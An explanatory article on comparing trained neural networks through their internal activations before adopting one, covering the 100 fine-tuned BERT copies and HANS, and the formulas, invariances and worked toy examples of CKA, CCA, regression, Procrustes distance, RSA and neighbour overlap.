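# Comparing two trained neural networks by their internal representations before adopting one

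## Why look inside two models with similar test scores

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate steps, and two networks can reach the same output through different steps. To compare those steps, an analyst feeds both networks the same inputs, records the activity inside each, and computes a representation similarity measure, a statistic for how alike the two records are. The best known of these measures is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers have mostly used these measures to study how networks learn, but the measures are also relevant to deciding whether to adopt a particular model.

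Suppose a company runs a classifier, the incumbent, that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. An engineer has trained a candidate to replace it, and both models label 84% of the examples in a held-out test set correctly. The score measures how often each model is right on inputs like those in the test set. The two models could still disagree on anywhere from none of the examples, if they make the same errors, to 32% of them, if their errors never coincide. The score also doesn't show which cues in the sentences each model relies on, or how each will perform when customers send kinds of sentences that the test set lacks.

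### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-documented case of this kind involves BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers routinely adapted to new tasks with a short second round of training called fine-tuning. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

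The copies were nearly interchangeable on fresh MNLI examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues ran the copies on HANS, a test set built to catch models that use shortcuts in place of grammar. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another whenever it reuses the other's words. This fails on a pair like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on HANS is a form of out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs that differ systematically from the training data. On the examples where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, the copies' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. Guessing would have scored 50%. On the subject-object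 swaps alone, the range was 0% to 66%. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) reused these models and put that range at 0 to nearly 60%. The copies behaved reasonably alike on the other five of the six main HANS categories, and practically all of them failed on passive sentences.

The low and high scorers seem to have learned different things. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group of copies that used syntactic features and another that treated a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. It also cites later work that sorted the same 100 models by whether a path of low error connects one model's weights to another's, and recovered essentially the same two groups. This difference was detectable inside the models but not from their MNLI scores.

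BERT is an old model by now, and the 100 copies are just one example of underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out scores. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics in which such models behaved very differently on inputs from a new setting.

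Small differences in test score don't help much in choosing among such models either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the base-size BERT 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases. The standard deviation of the runs' error was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 on the underlying distribution, which excludes the noise from using a finite test set. The top 15% of runs on the validation set did only 0.09% better than average on the test set. For the larger version of BERT, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so the differences between those runs were mostly real. Depending on the model, a candidate's half-point lead may therefore be noise.

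Where a suitable test exists, running it is surely the right way to compare two models. McCoy and colleagues found the spread with such a test, HANS, without examining activations. But HANS exists because linguists guessed in advance which shortcuts a model would learn. An internal comparison would be most useful for differences that nobody has thought to test for, provided that those differences show up in the activations for ordinary inputs. Ding and colleagues found that the HANS gap does show up there to some extent, but they found almost nothing for several other out-of-distribution tests.

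### Layers, activations and representations

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. Each position in the new list is a neuron, and the number a neuron produces for a given input is its activation. BERT-base has 12 hidden layers of 768 neurons each.

To compare two networks, an analyst first fixes a set of comparison inputs, the same for both. The representation of a layer is then the table of its activations on those inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field, write it as

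$$R = \left(f^{(l)} \circ f^{(l-1)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}\right)(X) \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times D},$$

where $X$ holds the $N$ comparison inputs, $f^{(1)}$ to $f^{(l)}$ are the layers up to the one of interest, and $D$ is the number of neurons in that layer. With 1,000 sentences and one list of activations per sentence, a BERT layer yields a table of 1,000 rows and 768 columns. A second network yields another table with the same 1,000 rows, in the same order, but perhaps with a different number of columns. A similarity measure takes the two tables and returns a score.

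To find out what a table contains, you can train a linear probe on it, which is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from a weighted sum of the activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the layer holds that property in a form that is easy to extract. Ding and colleagues, for instance, trained probes on BERT's last layer to predict whether a film review was favourable, and these reached about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. But each probe tests only one property chosen in advance, so two networks can do equally well on a handful of probes and still differ elsewhere. Ding and colleagues note that representations with similar probe accuracy on familiar data often belong to models with very different out-of-distribution accuracy. A similarity measure compares the whole table without needing a property chosen in advance, but its score is harder to interpret.

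Any such score needs a point of reference. The usual one is a seed pair, which is two networks trained identically except for random initialization or data order. (The seed is the number that starts the random number generator.) McCoy's 100 models contain 4,950 such pairs. If an incumbent and a candidate differ no more than seed pairs do, chance alone could account for the difference, but it could still be harmful, as the HANS results show.

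### Why neurons do not pair off

Comparing two tables column by column, neuron 1 with neuron 1, fails because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 768 neurons has 768! equivalent orderings, and there is no reason to expect two training runs to arrive at the same one.

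*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes several ways besides reordering neurons to change a network's table of activations without changing its output. In networks that use the common ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by any positive $\alpha$ and divide its outgoing weights by $\alpha$. One can also duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights, so long as its outgoing weights are zero.

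An analyst might instead match each neuron with its closest counterpart anywhere in the other model. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using sets of five GPT-2 models, small language models that differed only in random seed. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Among thousands of neurons, some will correlate well by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer. They counted a neuron as universal if the excess was above 0.5. In the medium-size model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, and in the small one 4.16% did.

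Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the exercise on the small model at three points in training and got similar figures, rising from 4.7% to 5.7%. The share depends on the cutoff. At the last of those points, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6. More interestingly, setting the output of all the matched, or universal, neurons to zero shifted the model's predictions substantially, while doing the same to all the others barely changed them. This is surprising because the others make up about 94% of the neurons, and it would be good to see the result repeated on larger models and on more than 5 million tokens. If this holds, the few matched neurons have a disproportionately large effect on the model's predictions. Even so, matching would leave out most of the table.

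Two layers can also carry the same information without a single matching neuron. For example, in one network's two-neuron layer, one input might produce activations (1, 0) and another (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one input. In a second network, the same inputs might produce (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7), so that the second neuron responds equally to both. The second network's activations are the first's rotated by 45 degrees. The two inputs are as far apart as before, and the next layer can undo the rotation with suitable weights. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) allowed for this by looking for matches between one neuron and several, and between whole groups, as well as between single neurons. Most measures in use today don't match neurons at all. They compare properties that stay the same when the neurons are reordered, and usually when the activations are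 rotated, such as how similar each input is to every other input within a layer.

### Similar inside, similar outside

Representational similarity is agreement between the internal activations of two networks, as scored by a chosen measure. Functional similarity is agreement between their outputs or their task performance. For example, McCoy's models agreed on 93.1% of labels. Functional similarity is much easier to interpret, because column 3 of a classifier's output stands for the same class in both networks, while column 3 of a hidden layer may not correspond to anything in the other network. Some pairs of networks are similar in both ways, some only in their representations, some only in function, and some in neither.

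Two networks can be highly similar in both their outputs and their internal representations. A trivial example is a network and a copy of it with the neurons reordered. Braun and colleagues give a less trivial example using two-layer linear networks, which can be analyzed exactly because they have no nonlinear step. Among all such networks that solve a given task, those with the smallest weights compute the same function and have the same similarities between inputs in the hidden layer.

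Two networks can give the same outputs while representing their inputs differently. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until the hidden activations of 1,024 training images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. No ordinary training run would produce such a network, so the example proves only that such a difference is possible, not how often it arises in practice.

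Changing only the final layer can produce the reverse case, similar representations with different outputs. Two networks may share every hidden layer, while the last layer of one names the digit and the last layer of the other reports whether the digit is odd. A comparison of their hidden layers would find them identical. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This is consistent with the example because the paper's definitions depend on what information about the input a layer preserves, and both networks preserve the same information.

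Finally, functional and representational similarity can both be low. Two of McCoy's models from opposite ends of the HANS range give different labels to many HANS sentences. As Klabunde and colleagues point out, when outputs differ, the representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Similar outputs, however, do not imply similar representations. The same two models count as functionally similar on MNLI sentences, so a claim of functional similarity means little unless it specifies the inputs used to measure it.

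### The decisions in view, and the access they need

Comparing models this way could inform four kinds of adoption decision, which differ mainly in what the buyer or engineer has available to compare against.

- Choosing between candidates. Several new models score alike and none has a record in use. A comparison can show which of them are near-duplicates and which differ, but not which is better.
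- Replacing an incumbent. The incumbent has a history, and its users know its failures. Here a large internal difference is a reason to test the candidate more widely before the switch, even if the scores match.
- Accepting a compressed copy. An engineer has made a smaller or cheaper version of a model, for example by distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. The original is the natural reference, and the aim is for the copy to behave like it.
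- Taking a model from an outside supplier. The buyer may know little about the training data or procedure, and so has more reason than usual to look inside.

Klabunde and colleagues report that researchers have used similarity measures to study the effects of model updates and to evaluate distillation, so at least two of these decisions have some precedent in research.

All four require activations from both models on the same inputs, which in practice means having the weights or an interface that exposes the internal layers. McCoy and colleagues published the weights of all 100 of their models, which allowed Ding and colleagues to compare the models' hidden layers two years later. Many functional measures need only inputs and outputs. If a supplier offers a model only through an interface that returns text, users can compare its outputs with another model's but not its internal representations,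 unless the supplier runs the analysis or hands over the activations.

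## How the measures work

Linear CKA uses dot products to compare how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Statisticians have known it since 1976 as the RV coefficient. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) brought it to neural networks, and it caught on largely because it could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different seeds, which older measures mostly failed to do.

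### Linear CKA, step by step

Let $X$ be the incumbent's table of activations at one layer and $Y$ the candidate's, with $n$ rows each and with $p_1$ and $p_2$ columns. A toy layer with two neurons and four inputs is enough to follow the arithmetic:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ -3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first neuron separates input 1 from input 2 by a wide margin, and the second neuron separates input 3 from input 4 by a narrow one.

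**Centering the columns** means subtracting each column's mean, so that every neuron's activations average zero over the comparison inputs. The columns of $X$ are already centered. They are also uncorrelated, so their CKA is 0 when each is treated as a separate one-neuron layer. Without centering, adding 10 to every activation in both layers raises the result to 0.95, because every dot product in both layers becomes large and positive. *The Confidence Score* (2026) gives this sensitivity to the mean as the reason for adding centering to an earlier measure, kernel alignment.

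**Take dot products between inputs.** The matrix $XX^\top$ has one row and one column per input, and entry $(i,j)$ is the dot product of rows $i$ and $j$ of $X$:

$$XX^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & -9 & 0 & 0 \\ -9 & 9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A large positive entry means two inputs push the layer's activations in the same direction, a negative entry means opposite directions, and zero means directions at right angles. For $n$ inputs, the matrix is $n$ by $n$ whatever the layer's width, so layers of different widths can be compared. Rotating the activations doesn't change the matrix.

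The measure compares the two matrices by multiplying each entry of $XX^\top$ by the corresponding entry of $YY^\top$ and adding up the products. The sum is large when pairs of inputs with large dot products in one network also have large dot products in the other.

**Normalize.** Divide by the size of each matrix, so that multiplying all of a network's activations by a constant has no effect. The result is

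$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top \rangle}{\lVert XX^\top \rVert_F \, \lVert YY^\top \rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\langle \cdot,\cdot \rangle$ is the sum of products from the previous step and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If you write each matrix of dot products out as one long list of $n^2$ numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, as *SOTAlign* (2026) shows.

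The right-hand form gives the same number. Each entry of $Y^\top X$ pairs a neuron from one network with a neuron from the other and is proportional to their covariance over the comparison inputs. So CKA also adds up the squared covariances between all the neurons of one layer and all the neurons of the other. A sum of squares can't be negative, so the score runs from 0 to 1 rather than from −1 to 1. The right-hand form also takes less computation when inputs outnumber neurons. With 10,000 inputs and two layers of 768 neurons, $XX^\top$ has 100 million entries and $Y^\top X$ has about 590,000.

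### Each direction counts by its variance

To see what a high score depends on, it helps to break each representation into principal components. The first principal component of $X$ is the direction in activation space along which the inputs vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each component $i$ has a strength $\lambda_X^i$, the sum of the squared activations along it, which is its variance up to a constant. It also has a pattern $\mathbf{u}_X^i$, a list of $n$ numbers, scaled to length 1, that records where each input falls along it. Kornblith and colleagues show that

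$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\, \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2 \cdot \sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}, \quad \text{where } a_{ij} = \langle \mathbf{u}_X^i, \mathbf{u}_Y^j \rangle^2.$$

For each pair of components, one from each network, the squared dot product $a_{ij}$ measures how similarly they spread out the inputs. The score is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the strengths of the two components. Two strong components that agree therefore add a lot to the score, while two weak ones have little effect whether or not they agree.

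In the toy layer, the two components are simply the two neurons. Their strengths are $3^2 + 3^2 = 18$ and $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, so the first carries 90% of the variance. Suppose that the candidate's layer is a copy of $X$ with the second column set to zero. Inputs 3 and 4 now have identical activations, so nothing computed from this layer alone can tell them apart. Yet

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{18 \times 18}{\sqrt{18^2 + 2^2} \times 18} = 0.994.$$

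The candidate has lost a tenth of the variance, but the score has dropped by only 0.006. This is because the normalization squares the strengths, and $2^2$ is about 1% of $18^2 + 2^2$.

Suppose instead that the candidate triples the second column. This loses no information, because the next layer could undo the change by dividing the relevant weights by three. But the two components are now equally strong, and CKA falls to 0.78. Linear CKA therefore gives this harmless change a much lower score than the destructive one.

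Duplicating the second neuron is another change that the next layer can compensate for. It gives a linear CKA of 0.994, the same to three decimal places as deleting the neuron. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two layers can carry equivalent features without a high linear CKA, because unequal scaling, duplication and redundant features all change the score.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted to weight components by variance, partly because they found that networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components. Gradient descent, the standard training method, also learns first along the directions of largest variance, at least in linear models. If trained networks share their large components and the small ones are mostly noise, a measure should favour the large ones. But a rare, critical distinction, such as the one between two kinds of contract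 clause that seldom come up, may account for very little of a layer's variance.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this weighting in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They started with random noise and adjusted it to raise its CKA with a small reference dataset that had one strong and one weak component. The strong component appeared early, but the weak one appeared only once the score was already high. When they maximized agreement under a Procrustes measure instead, the weak component appeared much sooner.

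### Kernels other than the dot product

The K in CKA stands for kernel, a function that scores how alike two inputs are. Linear CKA uses the dot product. The main alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{x}_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 when two inputs have the same activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Let $K$ and $L$ be the matrices of kernel values for the two networks. Centering the columns of $X$ wouldn't help here, since it leaves all the distances as they were, so one centers $K$ and $L$ directly by multiplying on both sides by $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, a matrix that subtracts means. (For dot products, the two kinds of centering come to the same thing.) The general formula is

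$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}}.$$

The numerator, up to a constant, is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. A true value of zero means complete independence with an RBF kernel, but with dot products it means only that no neuron in one layer correlates linearly with any neuron in the other. The usual estimate of HSIC tends to be too high on small samples, but there is a debiased version.

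Pairs of inputs much further apart than the bandwidth $\sigma$ have kernel values near zero, so a small bandwidth makes the score depend mainly on which inputs are close together. As $\sigma$ grows, the kernel approaches $1 - \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Centering a matrix of squared distances recovers the dot products, so RBF CKA approaches linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, which keeps the score unchanged when all activations are scaled by the same factor.

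The choice of kernel can reverse which change to the toy layer gets the higher CKA. With $\sigma$ set to 0.4 times the median distance, zeroing the second column gives an RBF CKA of 0.89, and tripling it gives 0.98. Inputs 3 and 4 are the closest pair in $X$, with a kernel value of 0.29. Zeroing the column merges them and raises that value to 1, while tripling it moves them further apart and lowers the value only to about 0.

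Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from the two kernels in most of their experiments, so a reversal this large may be uncommon in trained networks. Because of that evidence, most researchers have kept using dot products. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) calls the linear kernel "virtually ubiquitous". A published CKA score with no kernel named is therefore almost certainly linear CKA.

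### Canonical correlation and regression

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) disregards variance altogether. It looks for a weighted sum of the incumbent's neurons and a weighted sum of the candidate's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible over the comparison inputs. That correlation is $\rho_1$. It then looks for another pair of sums, uncorrelated with the ones already found, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left:

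$$\rho_i = \max_{\mathbf{w}_X^i,\, \mathbf{w}_Y^i} \mathrm{corr}(X\mathbf{w}_X^i,\, Y\mathbf{w}_Y^i) \quad \text{with } X\mathbf{w}_X^i \perp X\mathbf{w}_X^j \text{ and } Y\mathbf{w}_Y^i \perp Y\mathbf{w}_Y^j \text{ for all } j < i.$$

The usual score is the mean of the $\rho_i$ or of their squares. In terms of principal components, the mean square is

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1} \sum_i \sum_j \langle \mathbf{u}_X^i, \mathbf{u}_Y^j \rangle^2,$$

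with $p_1$ the width of the narrower layer. This is the numerator of linear CKA with the strengths $\lambda$ taken out. A component with a thousandth of the variance counts as much as the largest one. Tripling the toy layer's second column therefore leaves CCA at exactly 1.

CCA is fragile because it weights all components equally, and the weakest components of a real layer may be little more than noise. Two variants are meant to fix this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the weakest principal components of each layer, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then averages the canonical correlations of what remains. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every component but takes a weighted average of the correlations, $\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i / \sum_i \alpha_i$. The weight $\alpha_i$ is the sum of the absolute dot products between the $i$-th canonical variable and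 each of the incumbent's neurons, so it is large for directions that account for much of the incumbent's activity. Because the weights come from only one network, swapping the incumbent and the candidate can change the score.

Linear regression is asymmetric as well. It predicts every neuron of $X$ from a weighted sum of the neurons of $Y$ and reports the share of variance explained:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{LR}} = 1 - \frac{\min_B \lVert X - YB \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2}.$$

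The asymmetry may be useful when replacing an incumbent model. In the toy case with the zeroed column, predicting the incumbent from the candidate gives 0.90, because the candidate has lost 10% of the incumbent's variance, while predicting the candidate from the incumbent gives 1. An engineer can tell which model lacks something by comparing these two scores, but not from a single symmetric score.

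All of these measures are closely related. Kornblith and colleagues show that adding a penalty $\kappa$ to CCA replaces each strength $\lambda$ with $\lambda/(\lambda + \kappa)$. With $\kappa = 0$, every component has the same weight, and the measure is ordinary CCA. As $\kappa$ grows for both networks, the weights become proportional to $\lambda$, and after suitable normalization the score becomes linear CKA. If $\kappa$ grows for only one network, the result is linear regression. Choosing among these measures therefore mostly means deciding how much the weak components should count.

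### Why CCA fails on wide layers

Raghu and colleagues, who proposed SVCCA in 2017, argued that a similarity measure should be invariant to every invertible linear map, so that multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix $A$ doesn't change the score. The next layer can absorb $A^{-1}$ into its weights, so the network's output stays the same. Such maps include rotating the activations and tripling one column of them.

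Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this invariance cannot distinguish between certain representations. Suppose that a measure $s$ satisfies $s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z)$ for every invertible $A$. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two representations of the same $n$ inputs, each with $p \ge n$ columns and rank $n$, the highest possible. Then $s(X,Z) = s(Y,Z)$ for every $Z$.

To prove this, we first add $p - n$ rows to $X$, chosen at right angles to the existing ones. Since $X$ has rank $n$, this can give an invertible square matrix $X'$. We do the same for $Y$ to get $Y'$. Let $A = X'^{-1}Y'$, which is invertible and satisfies $X'A = Y'$. The first $n$ rows of that equation give $XA = Y$. So $Y$ is $X$ after an invertible linear map, and the measure must give both the same score.

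Now let $Z$ be $Y$ itself. The theorem then implies that $X$ and $Y$ get the same score as $Y$ compared with $Y$, a perfect one. Suppose an analyst runs 500 sentences through two BERT models and compares a layer of 768 neurons from each. CCA will return 1, as long as both tables have full rank. It will also return 1 for a BERT layer and a table of 500 by 768 random numbers. (Centering lowers the rank by one, so 499 columns are already enough.)

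Convolutional networks, a common design for images, make this worse because they compute the same set of features, called channels, at every position in the image. A layer with 32 by 32 positions and 128 channels has 131,072 activations per image, and few comparison sets have that many images. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by giving each position in each image its own row and keeping only the 128 channels as columns. This also preserves the spatial layout. If an analyst instead puts all the activations of an image into one row, a rotation-invariant measure will score a layer and a copy with its positions scrambled as identical.

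The theorem rules out CCA when inputs are few, but it doesn't apply when they greatly outnumber neurons. Text models can often meet that condition easily, because every token in a sentence can supply a row. Kornblith and colleagues also object that training isn't invariant to invertible linear maps, a problem that more inputs don't solve. Stretching some directions of a layer's activations changes what the network learns in further training, whereas rotating them doesn't under the usual random initialization. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* similarly mentions batch normalization, a standard training step that amounts to an invertible linear map yet changes how a network behaves.

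These objections are strongest for someone studying how networks learn. An engineer adopting a finished model doesn't plan to train it further and mostly cares about what the later layers can extract. For that purpose, Raghu and colleagues' argument is still somewhat persuasive, if there are many inputs.

### Procrustes distance, similarity analysis and neighbours

Procrustes distance compares the tables of activations directly, after the best rotation or reflection of one onto the other:

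$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F = \left( \lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2 \lVert Y^\top X \rVert_* \right)^{1/2}.$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions. The best rotation $Q$ has a closed form, $UV^\top$, where $U \Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$. When the layers differ in width, one can pad the narrower table with columns of zeros.

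Analysts usually divide each centered table by its Frobenius norm first, so that overall scale drops out. The squared distance then runs from 0 to 2 and equals

$$2 - 2\,\frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_*}{\lVert X \rVert_F \lVert Y \rVert_F}.$$

Both this fraction and linear CKA depend on the singular values of $Y^\top X$. CKA squares them before adding and the Procrustes formula doesn't, so the largest components dominate Procrustes distance less. Zeroing the second column of the toy layer gives a squared distance of 0.10, or 5% of the maximum, while CKA falls by 0.6%. But tripling the column gives a squared distance of 0.21, so Procrustes distance, like CKA, changes more for the harmless change.

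Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008 to compare brain recordings. The analyst computes a dissimilarity for every pair of the $n$ inputs within each network, lists the $n(n-1)/2$ values in the same order for both, and correlates the two lists. In the original version, the dissimilarity is 1 minus the correlation between two inputs' activations across neurons, and the lists are compared by rank correlation, so only the order of the dissimilarities matters. The choice of dissimilarity affects the invariances. Rotating the activations preserves Euclidean distances but not, in general, correlations across neurons, because these subtract an average over neurons that a rotation can change.

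Neighbour overlap keeps still less of the geometry. For each input $i$, one finds its $k$ nearest neighbours in each representation, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and takes the share that the two sets have in common. The score is the average over inputs:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i) \rvert}{k}.$$

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) says this captures "local topology" and ignores exact distances. A candidate could rearrange whole clusters of inputs relative to one another and still score close to 1. Klabunde and colleagues describe a variant that divides by the size of the union of the two sets instead of by $k$. If two sets of ten neighbours share five members, the overlap is 0.5 by the formula above and 0.33 by the variant. Scores from two papers may therefore not be comparable even when both use ten neighbours.

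### Formulas and invariances side by side

Klabunde and colleagues argue that a measure should be invariant only to the changes that the user considers irrelevant, and to all of them. With too little invariance, harmless differences lower the score, and with too much, the measure misses real differences. In the table, $X$ and $Y$ are centered, and the columns of $Q_Y$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the columns of $Y$. The lists $\mathbf{d}_X$ and $\mathbf{d}_Y$ contain the Euclidean distances between the inputs' representations in $X$ and $Y$, and $r_S$ is the rank correlation. Adding a constant to any neuron's activations doesn't change any of these scores.

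| Measure | Formula | Unchanged by rotation or reflection? | Unchanged by scaling all activations together? | Unchanged by any invertible linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | $\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2 / (\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F)$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| RBF CKA | $\mathrm{tr}(KHLH) / \sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}$ | Yes | Yes, if the bandwidth follows the median distance | No |
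| CCA | $\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i \rho_i$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Mean $\rho_i$ after dropping weak components | Yes | Yes | Only if the same components survive |
| PWCCA | $\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i / \sum_i \alpha_i$ | No | Yes | No |
| Linear regression | $\lVert Q_Y^\top X \rVert_F^2 / \lVert X \rVert_F^2$ | Yes | Yes | For $Y$ only |
| Procrustes distance | $(\lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_*)^{1/2}$ | Yes | Only after normalizing | No |
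| RSA, Euclidean | $r_S(\mathbf{d}_X, \mathbf{d}_Y)$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neighbour overlap, Euclidean | $\frac{1}{nk}\sum_i \lvert N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i) \rvert$ | Yes | Yes | No |

Unlike the other measures, PWCCA can change when a representation is rotated, because its weights refer to individual neurons. The theorem on wide layers partly applies to linear regression. If $Y$ has at least as many independent columns as there are inputs, a regression on $Y$ can predict any $X$ perfectly, so $R^2$ is 1 whatever the candidate has learned.

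Invariances describe only the changes that leave a score exactly the same. The toy layer is more informative about how much other changes move the score.

| Measure | Second column set to zero | Second column tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.994 | 0.78 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 of median distance | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| CCA | 1 or 0.5 | 1 |
| Linear regression, incumbent from candidate | 0.90 | 1 |
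| Squared Procrustes distance, normalized (0 is identical) | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| RSA, Euclidean | 1 | 0 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 1$ | 1 | 0.5 |

CCA has two values in the first column because only one direction is left to correlate. Its correlation is perfect, so the average is 1 if we divide by the one remaining direction and 0.5 if we divide by the original two. Software packages may differ in which divisor they use.

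The RSA row is extreme because four inputs yield only six distances, four of them tied, but the pattern has a general cause. Zeroing the column merges inputs 3 and 4, which were already the closest pair, so neither the order of the distances nor any input's nearest neighbour changes. (The overlap figures assume the same tie-breaking in both networks.) A measure based on ranks or neighbours can therefore give a perfect score to a candidate that has merged two inputs entirely.

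Linear regression and the small-bandwidth RBF kernel are the only measures in the table that clearly score the loss as worse than the rescaling. Four made-up inputs are too little evidence for choosing a measure, but an engineer who mainly worries that the candidate has dropped a distinction the incumbent made has some reason to run one of these alongside linear CKA.

### Similarity scores and true distances

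Researchers often turn a similarity into a distance by subtracting it from 1. *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025), for instance, defines the distance between a large model and the smaller model trained to imitate it as 1 minus CKA. This quantity is symmetric and is zero when two representations are equivalent, but it violates the triangle inequality, the rule that going from $A$ to $C$ directly is never longer than going through $B$.

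The three versions of the toy layer show that 1 minus CKA violates the triangle inequality. By this measure, the distance from the zeroed version to the original is 0.006 and the distance from the original to the tripled version is 0.219, for a total of 0.225. The CKA between the zeroed and tripled versions is 0.707, so the direct distance between them is 0.293, which is greater than that total.

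Taking the arccosine of CKA fixes this, because CKA is the cosine of an angle and angles obey the triangle inequality. The three angles are 6.3°, 38.7° and 45.0°, and the first two add up exactly to the third. Cloos and colleagues call this version angular CKA and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The arccosine doesn't change which of two candidates is closer to the incumbent or give weak components more weight. Procrustes distance already satisfies the triangle inequality.

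Williams and colleagues checked how often the problem arises in real data. For a distance defined as 1 minus a regularized average canonical correlation, they found violations in 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and in 10,128 of 100,000 pairs drawn from a large collection of image classifiers. Standard RSA produced violations in 14 of the 1,128 brain-region pairs. They didn't report a count for CKA. They also built trees that group the brain regions by similarity, and the faulty distance and its arccosine version gave noticeably different trees.

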